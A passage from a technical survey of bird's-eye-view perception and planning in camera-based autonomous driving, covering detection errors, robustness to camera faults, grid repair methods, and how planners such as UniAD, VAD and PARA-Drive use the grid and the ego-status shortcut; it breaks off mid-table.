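
### Missed and false detections

Occlusion and distance are common reasons for a missed detection. With the camera described above, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 43 pixels high at 50 metres, and a parked car may hide the lower half, including the feet, which would help in estimating the distance. *CAM3DNet* (2026), which focuses on detecting small and distant objects, describes the loss of detail in these objects' features as severe.

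With a lower reporting threshold, the detector finds more half-hidden pedestrians but also reports more objects that do not exist, and no threshold removes both kinds of error.

A detector trained on the ten nuScenes classes has no category for rare objects such as a horse or a fallen load, so it may misclassify or miss them. Gong and colleagues list such unfamiliar objects among the open problems for BEV perception. The detection score reflects little of this problem because it covers only the ten classes.

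### Speed, heading, road edges and smearing

BEVFormer's average heading error on the validation scenes is 0.372 radians, or about 21 degrees. Very different errors can produce a similar average. A detector that reversed the heading of one vehicle in nine and got the other eight exactly right would have an average error of 20 degrees.

Rounding alone can shift a road edge by up to a quarter of a metre in a grid of half-metre cells, and a painted line is much narrower than a cell. The overlap score exaggerates small shifts in thin shapes. If the network draws a one-cell-wide lane line one cell too far left, the overlap is zero although the line is only half a metre off. BEVFormer's 25.7% overlap for lanes therefore doesn't mean that it misses three-quarters of them.

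Smearing comes from the temporal step. If the network realigns the previous grid with a one-degree error in the car's estimated turn, a feature 50 metres away ends up 0.87 metres out of place. The learned sampling offsets have to correct for this and for the movement of other vehicles, and they seem to correct much of the misalignment. When Li and colleagues left out the realignment, BEVFormer's score fell only from 0.517 to 0.510. But average scores are a weak test of smearing, since many objects in a street scene are parked.

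### How the detection score counts errors

To calculate average precision, the program that computes the nuScenes Detection Score pairs predicted boxes with real objects under four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and averages the results. The five component errors use only the pairs within 2 metres. The table defines each error and gives results on the nuScenes test scenes for BEVFormer and two newer camera detectors. The results come from *PQR3D* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and, for BEVFormer, from Li and colleagues.

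| Measure | Definition | BEVFormer (2022) | RoPETR (2025) | PQR3D (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | Combines the six rows below | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Mean average precision | Balance of missed and false detections | 0.481 | 0.619 | 0.649 |
| Position error | Distance between centres on the ground | 0.582 m | 0.396 m | 0.383 m |
| Size error | 1 minus the overlap of the boxes once aligned | 0.256 | 0.254 | 0.235 |
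| Heading error | Angle between the headings | 0.375 rad | 0.249 rad | 0.210 rad |
| Speed error | Length of the difference between velocity vectors | 0.378 m/s | 0.163 m/s | 0.142 m/s |
| Attribute error | 1 minus the share of correct attributes | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.115 |

Only paired boxes affect the component errors. If a detector places a car 3 metres too far away, the box falls outside the 2-metre limit for pairing, so the mistake counts as one missed and one false detection. This lowers average precision but does not change the position error. A position error of 0.4 metres therefore describes only the objects that the detector placed within 2 metres of their true position.

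PQR3D's result uses frames recorded after the moment being scored, which a moving car does not have. RoPETR does not use them, so its figures better indicate what a car could achieve. Neither detector fills a BEV grid, and part of their lead over BEVFormer comes from a larger image network. The same change of network raised StreamPETR's score from 0.636 to 0.676. A version of BEVFormer with an extra training task and the same type of image network as the original scored 0.603, with a position error of 0.501 metres.

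### Cameras out of position

BEVFormer uses a projection matrix to find the image features for each grid cell. The matrix is correct only while the cameras point where they did at calibration. With a focal length of 1,266 pixels, a one-degree camera rotation moves the projected points by about 22 pixels, which is more than one patch on the finest feature map.

Tilting the camera up or down has the largest effect on distance. On a flat road, the distance to a point on the ground is also Z = fH/h, where H is the camera's height and h is the number of image rows from the horizon down to the point. For a camera 1.5 metres up, the point where a tyre touches the road 40 metres ahead is about 47 rows below the horizon. A one-degree tilt shifts it to row 25 or row 70, where the formula gives a distance of 75 or 27 metres.

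Li and colleagues added random errors to the calibration of all cameras. In their most severe test, the rotation errors had a standard deviation of 2 degrees about each axis and the position errors about 4.5 centimetres in each direction. BEVFormer's score fell by 14.3% in this test, or by 8.9% when it had been trained with small calibration errors.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, tested much larger errors, of up to 15 degrees about each axis and 10 centimetres in each direction, with new errors drawn for each scene sample. Fifteen degrees moves a projected point by about a fifth of the image's width, so errors this large are more like a camera knocked loose than gradual drift. Each row of scores below is for one fixed choice of cameras.

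| Cameras disturbed | BEVFormer | NCGR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.518 | 0.520 |
| One | 0.462 | 0.482 |
| Two | 0.437 | 0.479 |
| Five | 0.280 | 0.397 |

NCGR is BEVFormer with a correction step. For each cell and camera, a small network predicts how far to shift the sampling points in the image. A second network uses the camera's features to estimate how badly that camera is out of position, and this estimate scales the shift. Without the shift, NCGR scored 0.343 with five cameras disturbed, so the shift accounts for nearly half of NCGR's gain over BEVFormer. Most of the rest presumably comes from training on disturbed cameras.

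### Bad weather and missing cameras

*RoboBEV* (2023) set the pattern for testing BEV networks on damaged images. It alters the nuScenes validation images in eight ways: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour depth, and two kinds of camera failure. "Camera Crash" removes the same cameras throughout (two, four or five of the six, depending on severity), while "Frame Lost" drops cameras at random from moment to moment. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to 33 networks in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*.

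Networks that scored better on clean images generally also scored better on damaged ones, but they did not necessarily keep a larger share of their clean score. Xie and colleagues found that networks that use a long history of frames were more robust, as were those that build the grid without explicit depth estimates. Motion blur noticeably lowered scores but hardly changed the overall distribution of pixel values, so a simple brightness check would not detect it.

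In newer tests, the effect of losing a camera depended on which one it was. *Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (2026) used a car with both ordinary and fisheye cameras, whose very wide lenses make straight lines look curved. Losing the front-left camera lowered BEVDet's mean average precision by only 3.7%, though BEVFormer and PETR, a detector without a grid, lost more. Without the left side camera, all three lost about half of their mean average precision.

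In *Distortion-Aware PETR for BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole-Fisheye Cameras* (2026), PETR's mean average precision fell to 3.9% when both front cameras were missing, while a version adapted to fisheye distortion kept 17.5%. Even with the adapted version, the car would detect almost nothing ahead.

A system with lidar can fail even more completely. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) removed the lidar data from detectors that combine it with camera images, and mean average precision fell to zero although the cameras still worked. The detectors had learned to rely on a shared grid that included lidar features, and the camera features were not enough on their own. Adding a second route from the images to the grid that does not use lidar, and a small network that weights the two routes, brought mean average precision back to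 as much as 34.7%.

Repairs can also help large objects at the expense of small ones. *M²-Occ* (2026) fills in for a missing camera when predicting which parts of the space around the car are occupied. With the rear camera missing, it raised the overlap for occupied space from 23.5% to 27.9%, but overlap fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for pedestrians and from 7.4% to 5.5% for traffic cones. The overall figure still rose because roads and buildings fill far more space than people do.

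### Repairing a grid from its past

BEVFormer's temporal step mixes the previous grid with the current images, so damaged images still affect the result. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts what the current grid should contain without the current images, then uses them to correct the prediction.

They chose this design after small experiments with Lift-Splat-Shoot on noisy images, scored by overlap for vehicles. Repairing the image features gave 16.4%, the final output 18.7%, and the BEV features 31.6%. They also compared ways of using the past. A single frame scored 15.5%, BEVFormer-style attention to the previous grid 20.2%, and a prediction made only from the past 30.1%.

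RESBev's predictor takes the previous repaired grid and the car's motion since then. It compresses the 200 × 200 grid into 625 vectors, one for each square of eight by eight cells, and adds one more vector for the car's motion. A four-layer transformer predicts the next set of vectors, and a decoder expands them back into a full grid, f_pred. The repair step then compares this prediction with the grid built from the current images, f_corrupt:

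f_rec = f_pred + α × CrossAttn(f_pred, f_corrupt)

The cross-attention uses the predicted grid to look up matching features in the damaged one. The factor α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the retrieved features contribute to the repaired grid, f_rec. In training, the current images are always damaged and the previous ones only sometimes, and the network learns to reproduce the BEV features of the undamaged images.

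Zhuo and colleagues trained RESBev on five disturbances: fog, excess brightness, lost frames, and two adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes designed to mislead a network. They tested it on those five and on five others, including snow, darkness and failed cameras. The table gives BEVFormer's nuScenes Detection Score, averaged over three levels of severity. BEVDiffuser is an earlier repair method that uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise.

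| Test images | BEVFormer | With BEVDiffuser | With RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.518 | 0.537 | 0.533 |
| Disturbances seen in training | 0.338 | 0.441 | 0.511 |
| Disturbances not seen in training | 0.279 | 0.434 | 0.508 |

The detection score recovered almost to its normal level. Vehicle overlap recovered less, rising from 24.6% to 39.5% on the unseen disturbances, compared with 47.0% on clean images. RESBev slowed BEVFormer from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second on the test hardware.

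With RESBev, the number of black cameras made surprisingly little difference. Vehicle overlap was 39.8%, 39.7% and 39.6% with one, two and four of the six cameras black, while BEVFormer alone scored 31.1%, 27.4% and 23.9%. Losing three more cameras should lower the overlap, so the repaired grid probably comes mainly from the prediction. But in a test using Lift-Splat-Shoot, Zhuo and colleagues damaged 50 frames in a row and fed each repaired grid into the next prediction, and vehicle overlap fell by no more than 2.2% of its starting value. A grid built mostly from earlier frames should go out of date over that many frames, so the damaged images may still supply useful information.

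Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor cannot foresee sudden events, such as a car driving into the scene, so RESBev depends on the current images for those. If a car emerges from a side street while the camera facing it is black, the car appears in neither the prediction nor the images. Missing one such car would hardly change an average over all vehicles.

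## How planners read the grid

A planner can receive the contents of a BEV grid in several forms. The perception network may decode the grid into boxes and road outlines and pass on only those. It may instead turn the grid into a map of driving costs, or pass on the query vectors used to decode each object. Some planners attend directly to the BEV features. Boxes are the easiest form to check, and BEV features keep the most information.

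### Boxes and road masks

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested the most explicit way of reading the grid by keeping UniAD's trained perception fixed and replacing its learned planner with each of sixteen hand-written ones. The hand-written planners received UniAD's tracked road users with six-second forecasts, its predicted vehicle occupancy, a mask of the drivable area, the ego status and a command. Like UniAD, each planner returned six positions half a second apart.

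The planners had no lane map, so they first needed a line to follow. They drew a fan of curves from the car, kept those that turned as the command required, and chose the one that stayed longest on the drivable mask. They then searched for a path. One of the methods, hybrid A\*, joins short arcs that the car can steer and checks the car's whole outline against stationary obstacles. Finally, the planners timed the car's movement along the path by comparing its position at each moment with the forecast positions of moving road users.

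A planner can do this timing with a graph of distance along the path against time. Suppose a cyclist will cross the path 18 to 22 metres ahead, between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds from now. The planner blocks that rectangle of the graph. At a steady 8 metres per second, the car would be in that stretch of the path from 2.25 to 2.75 seconds, so its line runs through the rectangle. Ignoring the car's length, it must average more than 8.8 metres per second to pass ahead of the cyclist, or less than 5.1 to pass behind.

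Look ran the planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds extra cars. HUGSIM scores planners from 0 to 100 by multiplying route completion by an average for safety and comfort. Across 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the hand-written planners scored higher and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8. It used hybrid A\* to find a path, then adjusted the steering and acceleration to minimise a penalty based on comfort, speed, nearness to other road users and leaving the road. This planner hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner did so in 31.

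UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception network, so Look attributes these crashes to UniAD's planner. This is reasonable, although the two cars soon took different paths, so their cameras recorded different views. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car. Look did not repeat the runs with the true boxes, so perception, planning or both may have caused those crashes.

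The hand-written planners could not correct errors in their input. Against cars that steered towards them, the best one scored 12.9 and UniAD's planner 13.9, because UniAD's forecasts did not predict that these cars would turn. UniAD's road masks also often missed the side road that the route took, so the best hand-written planner left the route in turns more often than UniAD's planner did. HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which favours this hand-written planner. On nuPlan, which does penalise it, the planner scored 81.6 with true objects and a map, while a simpler planner that followed the map's route scored 90.0.

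### Scoring paths on a cost map

Philion and Fidler trained Lift-Splat-Shoot to output one number for each cell, the cost of driving there. They grouped the recorded car paths in the nuScenes training scenes into 1,000 typical ones, each five seconds long with a point every quarter of a second. The planner lays all 1,000 templates over the cost map, adds up the costs under each, and converts the totals into probabilities:

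p(τᵢ | o) = exp(−Σ c(x, y) along τᵢ) / Σ_τ exp(−Σ c(x, y) along τ)

Here τᵢ is one template, o is the set of camera images and c(x, y) is the cost of the cell at (x, y). If the costs add up to 3 along one template and 5 along another, the first is e² (about 7.4) times as probable. The car follows the most probable template. In training, the correct answer is the template closest to the path the human drove, so this step needs no labelled boxes.

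The network ranked the closest template among its top five choices in 15.5% of cases, compared with the 0.5% expected from random guessing. A comparable network that used a single lidar scan reached 19.3%, and one that used ten scans reached 25.0%.

A person can look at the cost map and see which areas the network avoids, but not why. A cell may have a high cost because of a kerb, a cyclist or a lack of human drivers there in the training data. The formula also gives each cell one cost for all five seconds, so a cell that is empty now but will have a cyclist in it three seconds later has the same cost whenever the car reaches it.

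ST-P3, a camera-based planner from 2022, samples paths and uses predicted occupancy to choose between them. In *VAD*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) count it among the planners that use a dense cost map. They argue that such maps take a lot of computation and that the hand-written rules often used to pick the lowest-cost path generalise poorly. In their nuScenes comparison, ST-P3 had a path error of 2.11 metres and ran at 1.6 frames per second, while VAD had an error of 0.72 metres and ran at 4.5. This is only weak evidence against cost maps because the two systems differ in many other ways.

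Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, scored paths with fixed rules and no training. They drew BEVFusion's detected objects and map areas on one 200 × 200 grid and moved the car's outline along each candidate path step by step. The score for a position is

S = Σ_c w_c r_c + I × p

where r_c is the share of the car's outline on map class c, w_c is the penalty for that class, I is 1 if the outline overlaps a detected object and 0 otherwise, and p is the collision penalty. Only walkways had a map penalty. The program adds up the scores along the path and prefers the higher total. If two paths tie, it prefers the one that ends nearer the target, and after that the shorter one.

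Pohl and colleagues made seven scenes with two hand-drawn paths each and asked 21 people which they preferred. The program's choice matched 124 of 146 votes (84.9%). Everyone rejected the path that hit a car and the one that used a walkway. Only 13 of 20 rejected the path that hit a cyclist, probably because the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified drawing.

The survey does not show that safety has to come first in the ranking. Putting distance to the target first gave the same 84.9%, because the two criteria never favoured different paths in the seven scenes. Pohl and colleagues also did not test perception errors, but judging by their figures, one error could change which path the program chooses. In the pedestrian scene, the path through the pedestrian took 61 grid steps and scored −100, while the safe path took 76 steps and scored 0. Had BEVFusion missed the pedestrian, both paths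 would have scored 0. The scene had no target, so the program would have chosen the shorter path, through the pedestrian.

### Queries in UniAD

UniAD passes object queries between its parts because a query can hold much more than the ten numbers that describe one of BEVFormer's boxes. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* that this reduces the effect of upstream errors, because a query draws on a wider area of the grid than a box covers. UniAD builds its BEV features with BEVFormer's encoder and then works in five steps.

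1. Track queries gather features from the grid. Each follows one road user from frame to frame until that road user disappears, and one extra query, the ego query, represents the car itself.
2. Map queries do the same for lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area.
3. A motion module predicts several possible futures for every road user. Its queries attend to the other road users, the map, and the BEV features around the point where each predicted path ends.
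4. An occupancy module predicts which cells each road user will fill at each future moment.
5. The planner combines the ego query with the command and attends to the BEV features once more, then outputs a path.

UniAD then corrects the path, which it does only when driving and not in training. It searches for the path τ that minimises

f(τ) = λ_coord × ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ_obs × Σₜ D(τₜ, Oₜ)

D(τₜ, Oₜ) = Σ (1 / (σ√(2π))) × exp(−‖τₜ − (x, y)‖² / (2σ²))

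The first term keeps the path close to the network's original output, τ̂. The second pushes it away from predicted obstacles, and the two λ values set the balance between the terms. D adds up the occupied cells (x, y) within a set distance of the car's planned position at time t, where Oₜ is the predicted occupancy. If σ is one metre, for example, an occupied cell one metre away counts 4.5 times as much as a cell two metres away.

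The occupancy map marks cells only as occupied or free, so a missed vehicle adds nothing to D, and a false detection shifts the path as much as a real vehicle would. The map may omit pedestrians, since Look describes it as vehicle occupancy.

In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues found that removing UniAD's path correction reduced its collision rate on nuScenes from 0.40% to 0.16% and its path error from 0.83 to 0.74 metres. The corrected paths often zigzagged near groups of objects. When the researchers left pedestrians out of the collision check, the 0.40% rate fell to 0.08%, so about four-fifths of the collisions were with pedestrians. A correction that steers only around vehicles could push the car towards a pedestrian, which may partly explain the worse results.

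### Vectors and training penalties in VAD

VAD also builds a BEV grid, but its planner does not read it. Agent and map queries gather features from the grid, and the network decodes these queries into vectors: a set of points for each lane divider, road boundary or crossing, and several possible future paths for each road user. The ego query attends to the agent queries and then the map queries, with the positions of the car and each element as extra input. A small network turns the result and the driving command into a path. Jiang and colleagues argue that a raster map, which fills in every cell, does not record which cells belong to the same car or lane line.

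The vectors also give VAD three penalties in training. The collision penalty is

L_col = (1/T) × Σₜ Σᵢ max(0, δᵢ − dᵢₜ)

where T is the number of future moments, i is the direction (sideways or lengthways), dᵢₜ is the distance to the nearest predicted road user in that direction and δᵢ is the required distance. Cars often drive side by side, so the required distance is shorter sideways. If it is 3 metres lengthways and the planned gap is 2.2, that moment adds 0.8 to the sum. The boundary penalty works the same way with the distance to the nearest road edge, and the direction penalty is the average angle between the path and the nearest lane divider.

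These penalties train the planner to keep clear of what the network predicts. A vehicle that the network misses in training causes no penalty, nor does a low-confidence prediction. On the road, VAD doesn't check its finished path against its vectors. If no query detects a fallen load, VAD's planner gets no information about it, whereas the BEV features that UniAD's planner uses may still contain a trace of it.

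Jiang and colleagues reported a path error of 0.72 metres and a collision rate of 0.22% for VAD on nuScenes, against 1.03 metres and 0.31% for UniAD. Much of the difference came from the scoring, because VAD's error at three seconds is an average over all moments up to then, while UniAD's is the error at that moment. When Weng and colleagues scored both the same way, VAD and UniAD had path errors of 0.78 and 0.83 metres and collision rates of 0.30% and 0.40%. UniAD did better in closed-loop tests. Look lists published HUGSIM scores of 32.1 for UniAD and 16.1 for VAD.

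### Reading the BEV features directly

PARA-Drive's planner gets information about the surroundings only from the BEV features. A planning query, combined with the command, attends to the grid, and a small network turns the result into a path. Mapping, motion prediction and occupancy prediction run in parallel on the same grid but pass nothing to the planner.

Weng and colleagues reached this design by changing how UniAD's modules connect. They first removed the path correction and the link from the map to motion prediction, which had passed on noisy lane features. They then gave the planner one kind of input at a time, along with the command. The table shows averages over three seconds on nuScenes.

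| Input to the planner | Collision rate | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| BEV features | 0.20% | 0.57 m |
| Motion queries | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
| Map queries | 0.20% | 0.58 m |
| Occupancy queries | 0.38% | 0.78 m |
| Predicted boxes | 0.97% | 1.10 m |
| Decoded map | 1.22% | 1.59 m |
| Decoded occupancy | 1.85% | 3.26 m |
| Command only | 5.88% | 4.66 m |

Queries gave much better results than the outputs decoded from them. Planning from motion queries, for example, halved the path error compared with planning from predicted boxes. Part of this gap probably comes from information about the car's own speed rather than its surroundings. Queries and BEV features draw on several frames and can encode how fast the car is moving, which a decoded map cannot. Speed matters a great deal on nuScenes, where *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open Loop End to End* (2024) reports that a network given only the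 ego status matches full driving systems.

PARA-Drive's planner doesn't use the decoded outputs, but it still depends on the network learning those tasks, because they determine what the BEV features contain. The next table shows the results when Weng and colleagues removed one task from training. "Wrong lane" is the share of planned positions in a different lane from the human driver's.

| Training tasks besides planning | Collision rate | Path error | Off the road | Wrong lane |
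|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20% | 0.57 m | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| No mapping | 0.16% | 0.53 m | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| No occupancy prediction | 0.64% | 0.82 m | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| No motion prediction | 0.60% | 0.86 m | 4.05% | 4.49% |

Removing mapping slightly improved the two usual measures, but the planner left the road more than twice as often. Occupancy and motion prediction seem to give the grid overlapping information. When the planner also received the motion queries, removing occupancy prediction did no harm (0.14% and 0.55 metres).

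The final version of PARA-Drive had a collision rate of 0.17%, against UniAD's 0.40%. Collision rates on the harder frames are based on very few cases. On the 686 frames in which the car turns or changes lane, PARA-Drive's rate at three seconds was 0.72%, or about five frames, and UniAD's was 0.73%.

In PARA-Drive, the other tasks pass nothing to the planner, so engineers can switch them off while the car drives. This makes PARA-Drive 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, but the car then produces no boxes or map to check. Even when the tasks are running, their outputs do not explain why the planner produced its path. The occupancy head may mark a pedestrian in the right cells while the planning query gives those cells little weight.

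### Reading only part of the grid

A planning query that attends to the whole grid has to pick out the few relevant cells among thousands. SSR, a 2025 planner, compresses the BEV features into 16 vectors chosen according to the navigation command, and plans from those. Wang and colleagues describe it as one of several attempts to give the planner a smaller input. The compression may discard information the car needs, such as the position of a cyclist approaching from the side opposite the turn.

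VeteranAD chooses where to look by following possible paths. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception in Plan*, start with 20 typical paths taken from human driving. For the first point on each path, the planner reads the image features and the BEV features around that point. It also attends to the detected road users, taking into account how far each one is from the point. It then predicts a small shift, ΔP_t, and adds it to the original point P_t:

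P′_t = P_t + ΔP_t

The planner carries information from each point to the next and scores all 20 paths after the last point. The Lift-Splat method builds the grid from the images of three front-facing cameras.

VeteranAD had a PDM score of 90.2 out of 100 on NAVSIM, compared with 84.0 for PARA-Drive and 83.4 for UniAD. The gap between PARA-Drive and UniAD was much smaller than on nuScenes. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of VeteranAD to see which ones mattered.

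| Version of VeteranAD | PDM score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 90.2 |
| Without reading the image features | 89.7 |
| Without reading the detected road users | 89.4 |
| Without reading the BEV features | 89.1 |
| All points of a path at once | 88.6 |
| Attention not guided by the paths | 87.5 |

Reading along the paths contributed more than any single source of features. Removing the BEV features lowered the score by only 1.1 points, but this understates the grid's role because the road-user features also come from it. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, VeteranAD's success rate was 33.85%. Zhang and colleagues show one failure in which the planner left the road during a right turn.

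BEVCast, from November 2026, uses the expected path earlier, while it builds the grid. A small network called the heat head predicts which coarse cells the car will cross. It learns from the recorded path, widened by one cell on every side, so its training needs no human labelling. BEVCast splits the 62 highest-scoring cells into 16 one-metre cells each and leaves the other 563 whole, so the planner reads 1,555 cells.

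The position of the fine cells mattered more than their number. Path error was 1.170 metres with no splitting, 1.160 with 62 random cells split, and 1.078 with 62 chosen cells split. Splitting 125 cells did not improve on 62. BEVCast also left the road less often than a planner using a full one-metre grid, and in right turns the rate fell from 9.24% to 4.72%. The time savings were proportionally smaller than the reduction in cells. Building the grid and planning took 15.6 milliseconds instead of 23.6, but the image network takes 33 milliseconds either way.

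When Wang and colleagues removed the unsplit cells, the path error hardly changed (1.069 metres), but the car left the road slightly more often (1.60% against 1.46%). The grid is coarse everywhere outside the expected path, so a child on the pavement shares a four-metre cell with whatever is nearby. BEVCast also receives no command, and where both turning and going straight are plausible, its single path can fall between the two.

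### Planning without a dense grid

Some planners skip the grid and gather camera features directly into queries for objects, lanes and the car itself. SparseDrive does this for detection, tracking and mapping, and predicts other road users' movements in parallel with planning the car's path. According to *Divide and Merge* (2025), SparseDrive's query for the car starts from the front camera image and an estimate of the car's previous status. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises SparseDrive for not letting motion prediction and planning interact. DriveTransformer also uses a limited set of queries for each task.

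The main reason to drop the grid is the computation it requires. A planner that uses queries also does not have to assign each image feature to a grid cell before selecting the relevant ones, so an error in estimated depth does not necessarily misplace an object in a shared grid.

A grid, however, can represent things that no query does, such as free space, an unfamiliar obstacle or the shape of a junction. VeteranAD performs worse without BEV features, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the loss of road information. Engineers can also train the grid with map and occupancy labels that apply to every cell.

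Test results do not settle whether a grid improves planning. SparseDrive's path error on nuScenes is 0.58 metres, against 0.72 for VAD and 0.55 for BEVCast, but these planners receive different inputs. On Bench2Drive, DriveTransformer, which has no grid, has a success rate of 35.01%, about the same as the 33.85% of VeteranAD, which has one. The planner by Holtz and colleagues also has a grid but succeeded about twice as often, so training and other design choices can matter far more than the grid. *AutoE2E*, which keeps a grid, had about a fifth of UniAD's path error at three seconds on one set of recordings, but its developers attribute this to UniAD not being retrained on those recordings.

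Vision-language-action models are large networks that take images and text and output a driving path, sometimes after reasoning in words. Many work from image patches and have no BEV grid. They may recognise rare objects that a detector trained on ten classes cannot name. Guan and colleagues list the link between a model's words and its driving as an open problem, because a model can describe a hazard correctly and still plan a path that does not account for it. Some language models do use a BEV grid. BeLLA, for example, uses BEVFormer's features.

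## Which parts of the grid planners rely on

Leaving a cyclist out of a BEV grid changes the plan only if the planner would have used information about the cyclist. Researchers cannot tell from overall scores which information a planner uses, so they remove or corrupt part of the input and measure how the plan or the driving changes.

### Planning without camera images

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues used nuScenes to test how much planners need their cameras. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command. They left out the car's past positions, which an earlier network, AD-MLP, also received, because a human driver had produced them. They also built BEV-Planner, which reads the BEV features with a planning query, as PARA-Drive does, but learns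 only from the recorded paths, without labelled boxes or maps.

The table shows averages over three seconds. The kerb collision rate, which Li and colleagues introduced, is how often planned paths cross a road boundary. It is a rough measure because cars can drive over some of the marked boundaries.

| Planner | Where ego status enters | Path error | Collision rate | Kerb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
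| Straight on at constant speed | Only input | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | Only input | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Grid | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| UniAD | Grid and planner | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Nowhere | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Grid | 0.72 m | 0.54% | 2.72% |
| VAD | Grid and planner | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| BEV-Planner | Nowhere | 0.55 m | 0.59% | 4.26% |
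| BEV-Planner | Grid and planner | 0.35 m | 0.34% | 3.16% |

Without ego status, UniAD and VAD had at least about three times the path error of Ego-MLP. They came close to Ego-MLP's error only when the planner itself received ego status. Leaving ego status out of the planner does not remove it completely, because the encoders in the released versions of both systems also use the car's motion to build the grid.

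Ego-MLP crossed road edges nearly twice as often as the best version of UniAD, so the cameras and the map task seem to help a planner stay on the road.

A network can often reproduce the next three seconds of driving in nuScenes by continuing the current motion, because the dataset is mostly straight driving. Only 13% of the test data involves turning, so handling turns badly has little effect on a planner's average score.

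The same imbalance can make useful information look harmful. When Li and colleagues also trained BEV-Planner to recognise the map, its path error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%. But its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, and its overall kerb collision rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%.

The usual averages also leave out a drawback of UniAD's path correction, which takes no account of road edges. The correction lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% in this test but raised the kerb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

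### Blank images and false speeds

Li and colleagues then took the version of VAD whose planner receives the ego status and changed its inputs without retraining it.

| Change to the input | Path error | Collision rate | Kerb collision rate | nuScenes Detection Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 0.455 |
| Simulated rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 0.291 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0 |
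| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 0.455 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 0.455 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 0.455 |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing, but its path error rose by only 9 centimetres. The resulting error was still lower than the 0.72 metres of the VAD version with working cameras and no ego status in its planner. The kerb collision rate rose by half, so the images did have some effect.

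The speed tests are weaker evidence of a fault, because a car's speed determines where it can be in three seconds and any sensible planner should respond to it. VAD's response is still worrying, because it planned for the false speed even though its cameras were working and it could in principle have detected the mismatch from successive images.

Training probably produces this behaviour. The network learns by reducing its path error, and if the ego status already predicts most of the path, little error remains to teach it to use the images. BEV-Planner's features fit this explanation. The strongest activity in the grid was ahead of the car without ego status, but adding ego status concentrated the activity close to the car and often behind it.

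According to *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), such tests show that the shortcut exists, but they don't show whether the network's features lack the visual evidence or contain it without affecting the driving. VAD's planner had access to its detections on clean images, which suggests the second explanation for at least some objects.

### Where the shortcut fails

Relying on ego status works much less well once a planner has to drive. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Bench2Drive, AD-MLP completed none of the 220 routes successfully and had a driving score of 18.05, against 45.81 for UniAD. AD-MLP also had the worst open-loop path error in that comparison, at 3.64 metres against UniAD's 0.73, so more varied driving shows the weakness of relying on ego status even in open-loop tests. Filtering out easy scenes, as NAVSIM does, has a similar effect. *Driving on Memory*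 (2026) describes ego status on NAVSIM as useful but not enough to compete with planners that use sensors.

Ego status can help some planners and harm others. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares planners with and without it in nuPlan's closed-loop test with replayed traffic. Two planners trained by imitation scored lower with it, falling from 61.25 to 54.76 and from 54.90 to 53.64. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from the results of its own driving in a simulator, improved from 78.79 to 90.38.

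A likely reason is that the car's motion in a recording already reflects what the human driver saw. If the car is slowing down, its driver has usually noticed something, so a network can learn to keep braking whenever the car is already braking. In a closed loop, the planner has to start the braking itself. Training penalizes it for failing to do so if it learns by driving, but not if it copies recordings.

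Another approach changes the network's structure. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a planner with two branches, one of which reasons about the scene separately from the ego status. On nuScenes, this planner depended less on the shortcut, though that is still an open-loop test.

### Fewer cells and better driving

Holtz and colleagues found a different problem in planners that do use the grid. The planning queries in their planner, BevAD, attend to the whole 100 × 100 grid, as they do in PARA-Drive, so each query has to select from 10,000 feature vectors.

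They reduced this number in two steps. A mask hides the leftmost and rightmost 20% of the grid, leaving 100 × 60 cells. The network then joins each square of cells into a single vector, called a token, and shrinks that vector so that it cannot hold all the information from the separate cells. They kept the encoder fixed while training the planners, so the differences in this table come from how each planner uses the grid. The path error is the average absolute difference from the expert's path.

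| Tokens the planner reads | Cells per token | Driving score | Success rate | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
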